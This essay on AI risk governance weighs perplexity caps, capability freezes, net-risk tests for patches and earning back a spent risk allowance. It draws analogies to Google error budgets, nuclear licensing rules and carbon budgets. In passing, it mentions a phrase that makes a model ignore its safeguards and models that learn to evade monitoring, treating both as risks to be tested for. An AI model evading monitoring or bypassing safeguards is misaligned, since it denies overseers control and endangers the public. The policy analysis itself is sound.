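Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to Faisal. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores 137. A cap set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

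Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to the summary of Kaplan's argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

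Pachocki had already conceded part of this. The essay lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity, and also proposes limits based on "other measurements". So the two disagree more about whether a cap on perplexity should be the main measure than about whether it is enough.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall trend of 13.3 points for such models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the rate of progress. It could slow progress even less than that, because companies under a cap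 would move their effort into post-training.

However, Kaplan's examples are mostly from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly. Since early 2026, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code, so the trend may not apply equally to other text. If it does, a cap now would hold back a much larger source of progress than it would have a year ago.

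Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity cap but rank it below other ways of pacing AI development. They think post-training existing pretrained models might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap. They also want limits on algorithmic research, since unused improvements would add to the overhang and could leak to rivals. The most sensible freeze appears to combine a perplexity limit that stops risky runs early with a benchmark cap on the finished model, measured with generous tools and compute.

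### The freeze in the worked example

In the worked example, assume that the training permitted at the present level adds 0.01% a month. Models in use still add 0.03% and actors outside the rule 0.02%, which makes 0.06% in total. If the freeze begins when the running total reaches 1%, and the monthly figures stay constant, the totals compare as follows:

| Response | Monthly risk | Total after one year | Total after ten years |
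| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything continues | 0.10% | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Capability freeze | 0.06% | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Full stop | 0.05% | 1.6% | 6.8% |

The freeze reduces risk by four-fifths as much as a full stop. It would match a full stop if retraining cut existing models' risk from 0.03% to 0.02% a month. But the result depends on capabilities staying at their current level. If better tools and longer reasoning raised the risk from models in use to 0.07%, the monthly total would be back at 0.10%. Some of this growth would also occur under a full stop, which leaves existing models in use.

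### Who catches up

A common ceiling on capabilities lets every developer below it keep improving its models. Without a freeze, followers have to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. The think tank CNAS (2024) reported that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months. Under a freeze, the frontier stays fixed while chips and algorithms improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model of a given ability needs only a ninth as much training compute after two years, so many more companies could afford to build one.

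Countries that never joined the freeze could catch up during it. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers learn a lot from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, and they would lose both sources in a halt. If a freeze let American companies keep publishing research and releasing models at the present level, China would probably catch up sooner than it would in a halt.

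More developers at the frozen level would probably mean more risk, even without new capabilities. A criminal can choose the provider with the weakest safeguards, and if a single company releases open weights, the capabilities of that model become permanently available. If catching up doubled the risk from models in use to 0.06% a month, the total in the example would reach 0.09%, eliminating most of the freeze's benefit. The increase would be smaller if the newcomers mostly took customers from existing providers and had similar safeguards.

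Freezing each developer at its own current level would prevent this within the countries that take part. It would also legally protect the leading companies from competition, giving followers a strong reason to oppose it. A regulator could instead let followers reach the common level only if their safeguards were as good as the leaders' and they did not release their models' weights. That seems better, but officials would have to judge the safeguards of each new model, which is more work than enforcing a ceiling.

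## The case for allowing only activity that lowers total risk

A halt on all frontier work would also halt repairs. Suppose that a week after the allowance runs out, researchers find a phrase that makes a widely used model ignore its safeguards. The developer could fix the flaw by retraining the model, but a strict halt would ban that, so anyone who learned the phrase could keep using it. Depending on how the rule is worded, it could also block a better filter for dangerous requests or the replacement of an old model with a safer one.

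A net-risk test would allow such work after the allowance runs out if it lowered total risk, counting any risk it added. In the worked example, a full stop leaves a monthly risk of 0.05%, of which 0.03% comes from models already in use. Banning new work doesn't reduce that 0.03%, but patching those models might.

The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) has proposed a looser rule of this kind. Once automated AI research passed a set threshold of danger, policy would encourage companies to move resources from the risky research into either making models and society safer or spreading the use of existing AI. A net-risk test is stricter, because wider use also adds risk and would have to pass the test too.

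### Google's error budgets

Software engineers use a similar rule. Google sets reliability targets for its services, such as handling 99.9% of requests without an error. The remaining 0.1% is the service's error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies the idea to an invented game service. If the service gets a million requests in four weeks, it can fail on 1,000 of them. Once errors over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. Normal releases resume when the service is back within its target.

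Halting releases makes sense because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. Under the policy, a team whose own bug used up the budget must work on reliability, but it may keep developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. The chief technology officer settles disputes about how the budget is calculated.

Google can run this system because a busy service produces many errors that its engineers can count. Even so, the policy needs special provisions for miscategorised errors. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter on setting such targets, adds that everyone with a stake must approve the target, the team responsible must agree that it is achievable, and the organisation must formally commit to acting on the budget. A society would need much the same agreement about its risk allowance, but would have to reach it without ever having observed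 the event whose risk it was counting.

An error budget also refills. If a service has 1,500 errors on one day and none afterwards, the freeze lasts four weeks, until that day drops out of the window. A cumulative risk allowance doesn't refill within its period, so the exceptions matter much more. A Google team can wait a month to release an improvement, but an AI developer might have to wait years. Even a short freeze can cause problems. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

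### The nuclear regulator's rule for changes

Google's policy exempts whole categories of work, without asking how much risk a particular fix adds or removes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does ask. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the operator of a nuclear plant can justify changing the design or procedures that its licence covers. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year:

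| Effect of the change on core damage frequency | How the NRC responds |
| --- | --- |
| A clear decrease | Accepts the change on this measure, whatever the plant's total |
| An increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, but looks for reductions instead if the plant's total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase of between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
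| An increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that quickly release a large amount of radioactive material. Operators also have to meet several requirements that don't depend on these numbers, such as keeping more than one layer of protection against an accident.

A nuclear plant that is already risky is allowed to add less risk. A society that has exhausted its allowance resembles a plant with a total risk above 1 in 10,000. The NRC might still consider a tiny increase at such a plant, but a net-risk test would allow none.

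Operators estimate core damage frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, then work out which combinations of equipment failure and human error would turn each one into core damage. Core damage is very rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. The engineers combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant.

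Frontier AI doesn't have data like this. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but nobody has failure rates for the steps between a missed request and a catastrophe. Unlike a valve, a model that learns to evade monitoring also doesn't fail at random.

The NRC treats its limits as approximate, even though it has much better data than AI regulators do. Operators must show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't change the result, and according to the guide, engineers can't yet calculate how the quality of a plant's management affects its risk. When the evidence is uncertain, the NRC expects operators to introduce a change in phases and monitor the results. AI regulators could copy that practice, for example by having a developer give a patched model to a small share of users first.

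AI regulators should be careful about copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's light treatment of changes that lower risk. The commission accepts that engineers can usually show a decrease in risk without detailed numbers, which is reasonable for an extra backup pump. But people often disagree about whether retraining an AI model has lowered the risk.

### A patch that pays for itself

Suppose a developer proposes a patch that would cut the risk from models in use from 0.03% to 0.02% a month. Retraining could also introduce a new flaw that the tests miss, which adds a one-off risk of 0.004%. The time the patch takes to pay for itself is the one-off risk divided by the monthly saving:

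0.004% ÷ 0.01% = 0.4 months, or about 12 days

The running total is higher with the patch than without it for those 12 days, and lower after that. If a full stop begins when the allowance runs out and the regulator allows this one exception, the total after a year is 1.48% instead of 1.59%. A rule that forbids any new risk beyond the limit would make the patch illegal and leave the society in more danger.

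The patch could still raise total risk if the developer's estimates are wrong. If people will use the model for another six months, the patch is expected to lower risk by 0.06 percentage points, which is 15 times the one-off risk. But if the developer has overestimated the monthly reduction by a factor of four and underestimated the one-off risk by the same factor, the patch lowers risk by 0.015 points over six months and adds 0.016, so total risk rises slightly. Errors of that size would be unsurprising in estimates of catastrophic risk, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to make both.

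A regulator could therefore require the estimated reduction in risk to be, say, 20 times the risk added. That margin would block this patch even if the developer's figures were right. A lower margin would let through more harmful changes. The best margin depends on how reliable the estimates are, so it should probably be small for a routine security fix and large for a newly trained model.

### Choosing the baseline

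The result also depends on what would happen without the patch. Over six months, the same patch can look excellent, moderately useful or slightly harmful:

| What happens without the patch | Risk over six months without it | Risk with the patch | Effect of the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users switch to a worse model with a risk of 0.05% a month | 0.30% | 0.124% | Saves 0.176% |
| The present model stays in use at 0.03% a month | 0.18% | 0.124% | Saves 0.056% |
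| The developer switches off the faulty feature, which cuts the risk to 0.02% a month | 0.12% | 0.124% | Adds 0.004% |

A developer would prefer the first comparison and has little reason to mention the last, especially if customers pay for the faulty feature. The NRC requires operators to analyze the plant as it exists and runs, which rules out speculation about a worse alternative. When a proposed change comes close to the limits, operators should also address whether they could achieve it with less added risk. An AI regulator would need both requirements, since the present model is a fair baseline only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit.

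A developer could also get a change that raises risk approved by bundling it with one that lowers risk. If the developer combined the patch with a new ability that adds 0.008% a month, the package would still lower the monthly risk from 0.03% to 0.028% and offset its upfront risk in two months. It would pass a simple net-risk test, even though the patch alone would lower the monthly risk to 0.02%.

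If any part of a combined request raises risk, the NRC requires the operator to calculate each part's contribution. Operators also shouldn't offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones, such as an earthquake. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from justifying a higher risk of everyday misuse by claiming to have lowered the risk of some remote scenario.

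A developer might also introduce a flaw and then seek approval to remove it. The regulator should still approve the repair, because it lowers future risk. Whether the developer should earn back any allowance for it is a separate question.

### Releasing a safer model to replace a worse one

A developer may argue that a new model lowers total risk because people will use it in place of a more dangerous one. Suppose the old model adds 0.03% to total risk each month, and the new one carries a third of the risk for the same amount of use. If everyone switches and total use stays the same, the monthly addition falls to 0.01%.

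But the new model may also attract new uses. Suppose it becomes as popular as the old model was, but only a quarter of the old model's use moves to it. The old model then adds 0.0225% and the new one 0.01%, so the total rises to 0.0325%. In this example, more than a third of the old use must move for the release to lower risk.

Counting how many users switch to a safer model can also mislead, because people planning attacks have the least reason to switch and may be the last to do so. If the old model has open weights, they never have to switch. The claim that a new model lowers total risk by replacing an older one is easiest to check when one developer owns both, because the regulator can approve the new model on condition that the developer withdraws the old one.

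Judging whether a new model would replace a rival's requires a prediction about the rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading and a following country and shows how much this prediction can matter. If the calculation ignores the follower, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. If the follower races ahead regardless, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. A waiting period, which delays the use of new models in AI research, lowers the chance from 75% to 68% in the first calculation and raises it from 80% to 87% in the second.

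These results give some support to a careful developer who says that stopping would let a careless one take the lead, but they don't help a regulator decide which developer is careful. Two rivals can each claim to be displacing the other, and a regulator who believed both would approve both projects and so permit the race between them.

### Telling safety research from capability research

Research is harder to judge than a patch, because its benefits come later and the same discovery can make models both safer and more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully would prevent some accidents, but it would also make the model more useful to someone building its successor.

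In their plan for auditing compute, Larsen and Dean count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. In their sample disclosure, research with minimal effects on capability uses 4% of the company's compute. Their strict definition suits a cap on capability research, but once the risk allowance runs out, it would exclude mixed projects that lower total risk. A looser definition would encourage companies to relabel their ordinary research as safety work.

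Mislabelling is one of Larsen and Dean's biggest worries, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception. They suggest that companies make regular disclosures, perhaps every two weeks, each describing about 30 projects labelled as non-capability work and chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled projects use 10% of the compute labelled non-capability, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If they use 2%, the chance is 45% for one disclosure and 97% over three months. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

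Random checks also work only if the accounts are complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. A company could evade a rule that permits only safety research in the same way.

### Requiring companies to publish their safety work

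Lifland and colleagues propose a way to avoid classifying research. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, to "transparent safety work" and publish all the code and outputs from it, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that the company had published the work, not whether it counted as safety research. A company would gain little by doing capability research with this compute, because its competitors would get the results for free, and outsiders could easily spot a flagrant violation.

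The proposal pairs this minimum with another, such as 70% of compute for serving outside customers. Together they would leave 5% for everything else, including private capability research.

Publication removes much of the commercial motive for disguising capability research, but the research can still be dangerous. A more efficient training method is just as useful to developers in countries that never agreed to the rule, and publishing it could raise the 0.02% monthly risk that comes from them. Detailed research on how safeguards fail could help attackers. A net-risk test would therefore have to count the risk of publication itself, and the exceptions would need careful drafting.

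Nobody has a well-founded figure for the share of compute that should go to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes 25% because safety often accounts for 20–30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant. The commitment would apply once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Spending on safety equipment in a mature industry is weak evidence about how much research a new one needs, and ptd admits that the proposal doesn't go far enough. Still, 25% would be a large increase. Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

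### How much more safety compute might achieve

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models what could happen if safety research received a larger share of compute. The model covers a single developer during the same 18-month sprint as Gan's paper on risk ceilings. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75% in the main version and 25% in a less pessimistic one.

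Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from the models they already run, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

When research gets its usual 5% of compute, the learning speed is 1, and each month of research cuts the danger of a given model by about 8%. Nearly tripling the share, to 14.8%, raises the speed to only 1.36 and the monthly cut to about 11%. The larger cuts still accumulate, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

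Doing more of the safety research early improves the result further, because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later. Gan looked for plans that take all the extra compute for safety research from customers, reduce the value of customers' services by no more than 11.5% over the 18 months, and leave capability research at full speed. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less pessimistic version. Plans that reduce the value of services more, or that also slow capability research, can lower the chance further.

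These results depend on how productive safety research is, and Gan had no data on that. Gan chose the rate to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which Gan reads as meaning that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, moving compute to it from capability research would actually raise the risk, because the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability. (This applies to a steady slowdown. An early pause can still lower the risk.)

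The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level. When Gan drops that assumption, a plan with a fixed safety share leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's calculations also suggest that it is worth some effort to distinguish safety research from capability research. They compare a regulator who must choose a fixed plan in advance with one who already knows how safety research works. If safety research doesn't advance capabilities, the first regulator's lack of knowledge adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If it does, the lack of knowledge can add up to 5.9 points, because a better-informed regulator would have demanded more safety work.

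The fall from 25% to 14% does not prove that the developer's plan passes the net-risk test, because it is measured against carrying on at full speed, which an exhausted allowance is supposed to rule out. Half of the developer's compute still goes to capability research throughout, and the remaining 14% risk is many times larger than a 1% allowance. Compared with a halt, the extra safety research could well pass the test, but the capability research would almost certainly fail.

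## The case for earning allowance back

A net-risk test would let a halted developer repair its models but would probably never let it resume building more capable ones. Earning allowance back would let the developer resume that work once it had demonstrated a large enough gain in safety.

One argument for letting companies earn allowance back is that it would preserve their incentive to improve safety after the allowance runs out. Until then, lower risk makes the allowance last longer: 1% lasts ten months at a monthly risk of 0.10% but 25 months at 0.04%. Once it runs out, a company that can't release stronger models however safe it becomes has little commercial reason to keep paying safety researchers. Earning allowance back would restore that reason, and the company could act on it during the halt. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, models safety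 research as continuing to produce knowledge while capability research is paused.

The other argument is that a limit set in ignorance should loosen as knowledge grows, as OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is must assume it is barely productive enough and demand a long delay, so customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, seven and a half months of pure safety work would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%. New knowledge could also show that the original limit was too loose.

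### How a carbon budget works

Climate policy has the best-developed example of a fixed total that people expect to exceed and then bring back down. Long-term warming from carbon dioxide is almost proportional to the total amount people have emitted. Scientists can therefore estimate how much more the world can emit before warming passes a chosen limit, which is called the remaining carbon budget. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts this budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up the budget in a little over three years.

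The calculation starts from the 1.24 °C of human-caused warming in the decade to 2025. Other gases and particles will probably add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C, so 0.16 °C allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. Emissions since then, plus a small deduction for effects such as thawing permafrost, use up about 220 billion tonnes, which leaves roughly the published figure.

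The answer also depends on how confident people want to be of staying below 1.5 °C. For an 83% chance, the remaining budget is only 30 billion tonnes, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), and emissions will use that up during 2026. If people accept a lower chance, the same science implies that the budget will last three years.

### Exceeding the budget and coming back

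Climate scientists call a temporary rise above the limit an overshoot. Reversing one would require carbon dioxide removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by planting forests or by burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon underground. Once removals exceed emissions, net emissions are negative and temperatures can start to fall.

Many plans for meeting the 1.5 °C limit depend on earning allowance back by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* that these plans rely on removal too heavily. They simulated one emissions path about 2,200 times, varying how strongly the climate responds. In the median run, warming peaks near 1.5 °C and the path needs no net-negative emissions. But in a quarter of the runs, bringing warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100 would take at least 400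 billion tonnes of net removal. Removal methods other than forestry currently capture about 2 million tonnes a year and would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050.

Some damage remains even if temperatures fall. Schleussner and colleagues expect each century above 1.5 °C to add 40 cm to the roughly 80 cm of sea-level rise that would occur by 2300 without an overshoot. Bringing temperatures down slowly is still worthwhile, since it avoids about 40 cm of sea-level rise compared with holding them at their peak. They conclude that an overshoot leads to a different climate than avoiding one would, and that only rapid cuts in emissions reliably reduce the risk.

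Removal may also work less well after a large overshoot. After a small one, Forster and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting a tonne warmed it. In some models, this symmetry weakens as the overshoot grows.

### Making emitters owe a removal

An overshoot of a carbon budget is temporary only if somebody pays to remove the excess carbon dioxide. Bednar, Obersteiner and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the net negative carbon economy*, proposed that a company emitting beyond the budget should take on a carbon removal obligation, a debt in tonnes of carbon dioxide that it repays by removing that amount later. Until then the company would pay interest, partly to cover the risk that it never removes the carbon dioxide. A central bank would set the basic rate, and commercial banks would charge unreliable companies more.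 If a company defaulted, its bank would owe the removal.

Interest on a carbon debt discourages companies from emitting now and promising to clean up later. When Bednar and colleagues simulated paths to 2 °C with an interest rate of 8%, the median path stayed within its budget throughout. They also warn that companies might bet that governments will relax the targets, put off cutting emissions, and then lobby to have their debts cancelled.

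Later work takes up these weaknesses. Lessmann, Gruner and colleagues warn in *Emissions trading with clean-up certificates* that a company could escape its obligation by going bankrupt, or by passing it to another firm that goes bankrupt on purpose. They suggest that companies deposit enough collateral to cover removal. Governments can't be relied on either, because removal gets cheaper with time and a regulator always saves money by postponing the deadline. Lessmann and colleagues would therefore give the job to an independent carbon central bank. The news site Grist quotes a critic who found it "pretty scary" to rely on monetary policy for planetary health after the 2008 financial crisis. Bednar acknowledged that banks might bundle and resell the debts, as they did with mortgages before that crisis, and called this the main challenge.

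### Where the analogy breaks down

Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air stops it from warming the planet further, but a past chance of catastrophe leaves nothing to remove. If a company ran a dangerous experiment in March and nothing happened, no safety work in April can change how dangerous the experiment was.

Getting through a month without a catastrophe does not restore a company's allowance. A cumulative allowance counts risk as judged at the start of the period, so the risk taken in March still counts even after March has passed safely. If the allowance refilled after every safe month, a society could run a 1% risk each month indefinitely, which adds up to a 70% chance of catastrophe over ten years.

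Continuing exposure is different, because a developer can still reduce the risk from a model in use by improving its safeguards or withdrawing it. Poor security is also a continuing risk, since someone could steal the weights at any time until the security is fixed. The closest equivalent to carbon removal might be finding and deleting a stolen copy of a model, or finding and removing a hidden flaw that an attacker has planted, though even these repairs reduce only future risk.

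The carbon analogy suits a limit on current risk better than a cumulative allowance, which also counts risk from earlier months. For example, under the risk budget that Banerjee and Raju propose for a single AI system, a company that makes the system safer frees some of the budget immediately, because earlier months don't count.

### The credit calculation

Suppose safety work cuts the monthly risk in the worked example from 0.10% to 0.04%. The developer asks for credit for the 0.06% it avoids each month, which comes to 0.72% over a year. But the remaining 0.04% a month still adds about 0.48% to the risk actually incurred over that year. If the regulator subtracts the credit from the running total, the official figure falls by 0.24 percentage points even though the actual total has risen.

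The developer could then spend the 0.24 points by returning to a monthly risk of 0.10% for 2.4 months, and start earning again:

| Time | Official total with credits | Risk actually incurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the allowance runs out | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| After a year at 0.04% a month | 0.76% | 1.47% |
| After another 2.4 months at 0.10% a month | 1.00% | 1.71% |
| After ten such cycles, or 12 years | 1.00% | 7.9% |

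The official total never exceeds the limit, yet the society ends up taking nearly eight times the risk it agreed to.

Like the net-risk test, the credit depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If the developer persuades the regulator that the monthly risk was heading for 0.20%, the avoided risk rises to 0.16% a month and the credit to 1.92% a year, for the same safety work. The more recklessly a company says it would have behaved, the larger its credit. Carbon markets have had the same problem with credits for avoided emissions. *Beyond emissions trading to a negative carbon economy*, by Bednar, Macinante and colleagues, sets out a later version of the removal-obligation plan that excludes such credits and lets a company settle its debt only with carbon that somebody has removed. Under the same rule, a risk allowance could give no credits, because nobody can remove past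 risk.

### Three things people might mean by earning back

The phrase "earning back" covers three different changes, and only one of them makes room under the original limit:

| What changes | Risk already incurred | Room under the original limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator refunds spent risk | Stays the same | Appears only in the accounts |
| The developer lowers future monthly risk | Stays the same | None, though any remaining allowance lasts longer |
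| The regulator corrects an earlier overestimate | Stays the same, but the estimate of it falls | Real, if the correction is right |

Climate scientists routinely correct their estimates of the remaining carbon budget. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet the estimated budget for 1.5 °C was 130 billion tonnes both before and after that year. Climate Change Tracker explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely made up for the year's emissions. The tonnes restored to the budget came from this new estimate and were not earned by cutting emissions.

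Over a longer period, though, corrections have reduced the budget. It is now about 370 billion tonnes smaller than the one the UN's climate panel calculated, counting from the start of 2020. Emissions since then account for around 250 billion tonnes of the difference. Most of the rest, according to Forster and colleagues, comes from better modelling of aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet and will become scarcer as countries cut pollution.

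For AI, suppose an assessor has counted 0.10% a month for ten months, which uses up the 1% allowance. New evidence then shows that models in use contributed 0.01% a month, not 0.03%. The correct total is 0.8%, which is a sound reason to let work resume for two and a half months at the corrected rate of 0.08%. But companies would pay for studies that look for overestimates, and few people would pay to look for underestimates. The regulator should therefore re-estimate the whole total on a fixed schedule and accept the result whether the total rises or falls.

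A run of safe months does little to justify a correction. Suppose experts think it equally likely that the true monthly risk is 0.1% or 1%. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance that the lower figure is right rises only from 50% to 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 27 years without a catastrophe.

Lowering the future rate of risk strengthens the case for granting a new allowance, though it can't restore one that has run out. A further 0.5% would last five months at the old rate and about a year at 0.04% a month. By granting it, the society would openly accept a total risk of 1.5%. That seems more honest than keeping the limit at 1% and using credits to hide the increase.

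### What a restart would have to show

A developer asking to restart should have to show how much risk the new work adds. Suppose the lower monthly rate of 0.04% consists of 0.01% from models in use, 0.01% from more cautious frontier work, and 0.02% from actors outside the rule. Although this is lower than the 0.05% that remained under the original full stop, the developer could have cut the risk to 0.03% by making its existing models safer without resuming frontier work. It therefore has to justify the 0.01% a month that the restart adds.

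Evidence from present models may be of little use in judging the next one. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would exceed the ceiling on monthly risk by a factor of 57 if safety research made no progress, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, they would take almost three years. Halving the danger once is real progress, but it earns a developer at most a small step forward.

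Evidence for a restart would have to come from measurable events that might lead to a catastrophe. Outside testers could try to steal the weights, get past the safeguards against weapons requests, or train a model to evade monitoring and see whether the developer catches it. The tests should include attacks that the developer hasn't seen. For a new model, the developer could predict the results before training, then take a step small enough to check the predictions at little risk.

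Even good test results are hard to convert into a reduction in risk. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. If the success rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes one attempt is ten times less likely to succeed. But for an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once falls by only about a third, from near certainty to 63%.

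The developer should bear the burden of proof. It holds most of the evidence and earns most of the profit, while the public suffers most of the harm if the evidence is wrong. Society has also taken all the risk it meant to take, so a lack of proof of danger isn't a good enough reason to take more.

If no developer could meet the burden of proof, a temporary halt would become permanent and developers would lose the incentive to invest in safety. The regulator should therefore publish the tests in advance and decide within a fixed time. If it refuses a request, it should have to tell the developer what evidence is missing. Developers would still concentrate on whatever the tests measure, so assessors would need some freedom to add new tests when they find a danger that the published ones missed.

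### Guarding against inflated credits

A society that still wants a formal system of credits could hold part of the allowance in reserve from the start, so that credits release risk it has already agreed to accept. For example, frontier work could stop at 0.7%, with the last 0.3% available only to developers that pass the restart tests. The total would stay within 1%, however generous the assessors were.

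The regulator should credit only the risk reduction that the evidence establishes, which is usually less than the developer's best estimate. If the developer thinks it has cut monthly risk by 0.06 points, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.02 to 0.08, the regulator should count 0.02. Carbon markets can build in a similar margin by making companies remove more than a tonne for every tonne they emit. Lessmann and colleagues estimate that companies would accept removing up to 2.3 tonnes per tonne emitted in the study's reference scenario.

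Credit for promised safety work would be the riskiest kind. Under the carbon removal obligations, a company can emit first and clean up later, because the carbon will still be there. An AI developer that takes the risk first may cause a catastrophe before it does the safety work. So developers should earn credit only after the work has improved safety, and preferably after a further delay, since attackers often need months to find a way around a new safeguard.

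Developers would be less likely to make false claims if hiding unfavourable results could lose them their unused credits and a large deposit. The discovery of bad evidence has to trigger the penalty, because nobody could collect a deposit after a catastrophe that ended human control. The penalty can't undo any risk a developer took while a false credit was valid, which is another reason to release credits in small amounts. Developers also shouldn't earn credit for repairing flaws they introduced, because they could then gain credit by creating flaws.

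If several developers share an allowance, the one that used most of it shouldn't get credits first. *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility* measures a similar kind of responsibility by adding a region's past emissions to those expected before it reaches net zero, then subtracting its fair share of the carbon budget. In the paper's main example, everyone in the world has an equal share from 1990 onward. A similar account for AI would record each developer's share of the risk, including risk from its models still in use. Developers also shouldn't be able to sell credits, because a careful company could then pass its permission to a careless one.

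These safeguards conflict with the reserve, because some risk continues during a halt and uses the reserve up. After frontier work ends at 0.7%, models in use and outside actors still add 0.05% a month, so a six-month wait for credit would use up the entire 0.3%. If the developer made its existing models safer on the first day, the background risk would fall to 0.03% a month and 0.12% would be left after the wait, enough for three months of work at 0.04% a month. A larger reserve would leave more, but frontier work would have to stop earlier.

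## The case against an automatic halt

An automatic halt is triggered by risk that a society has already taken. Suppose one country has used up its 1% allowance and another has used only 0.2%, but both face the same monthly risk and expect the same benefits from AI. The rule would stop frontier work in the first country and allow it in the second. Opponents of automatic halts think each country should instead decide based on whether the benefits of continuing justify the danger ahead.

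The answer to that question can be yes every month, because a 0.10% risk rarely looks large enough to justify stopping. But ten years of such months add up to a risk of 11%. A society fixes a total in advance to avoid drifting into a risk it would have refused at the start.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Someone can reject an automatic halt and still support slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons for not stopping or pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. In the earlier of the two essays, Amodei suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay would therefore mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured. Amodei's own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

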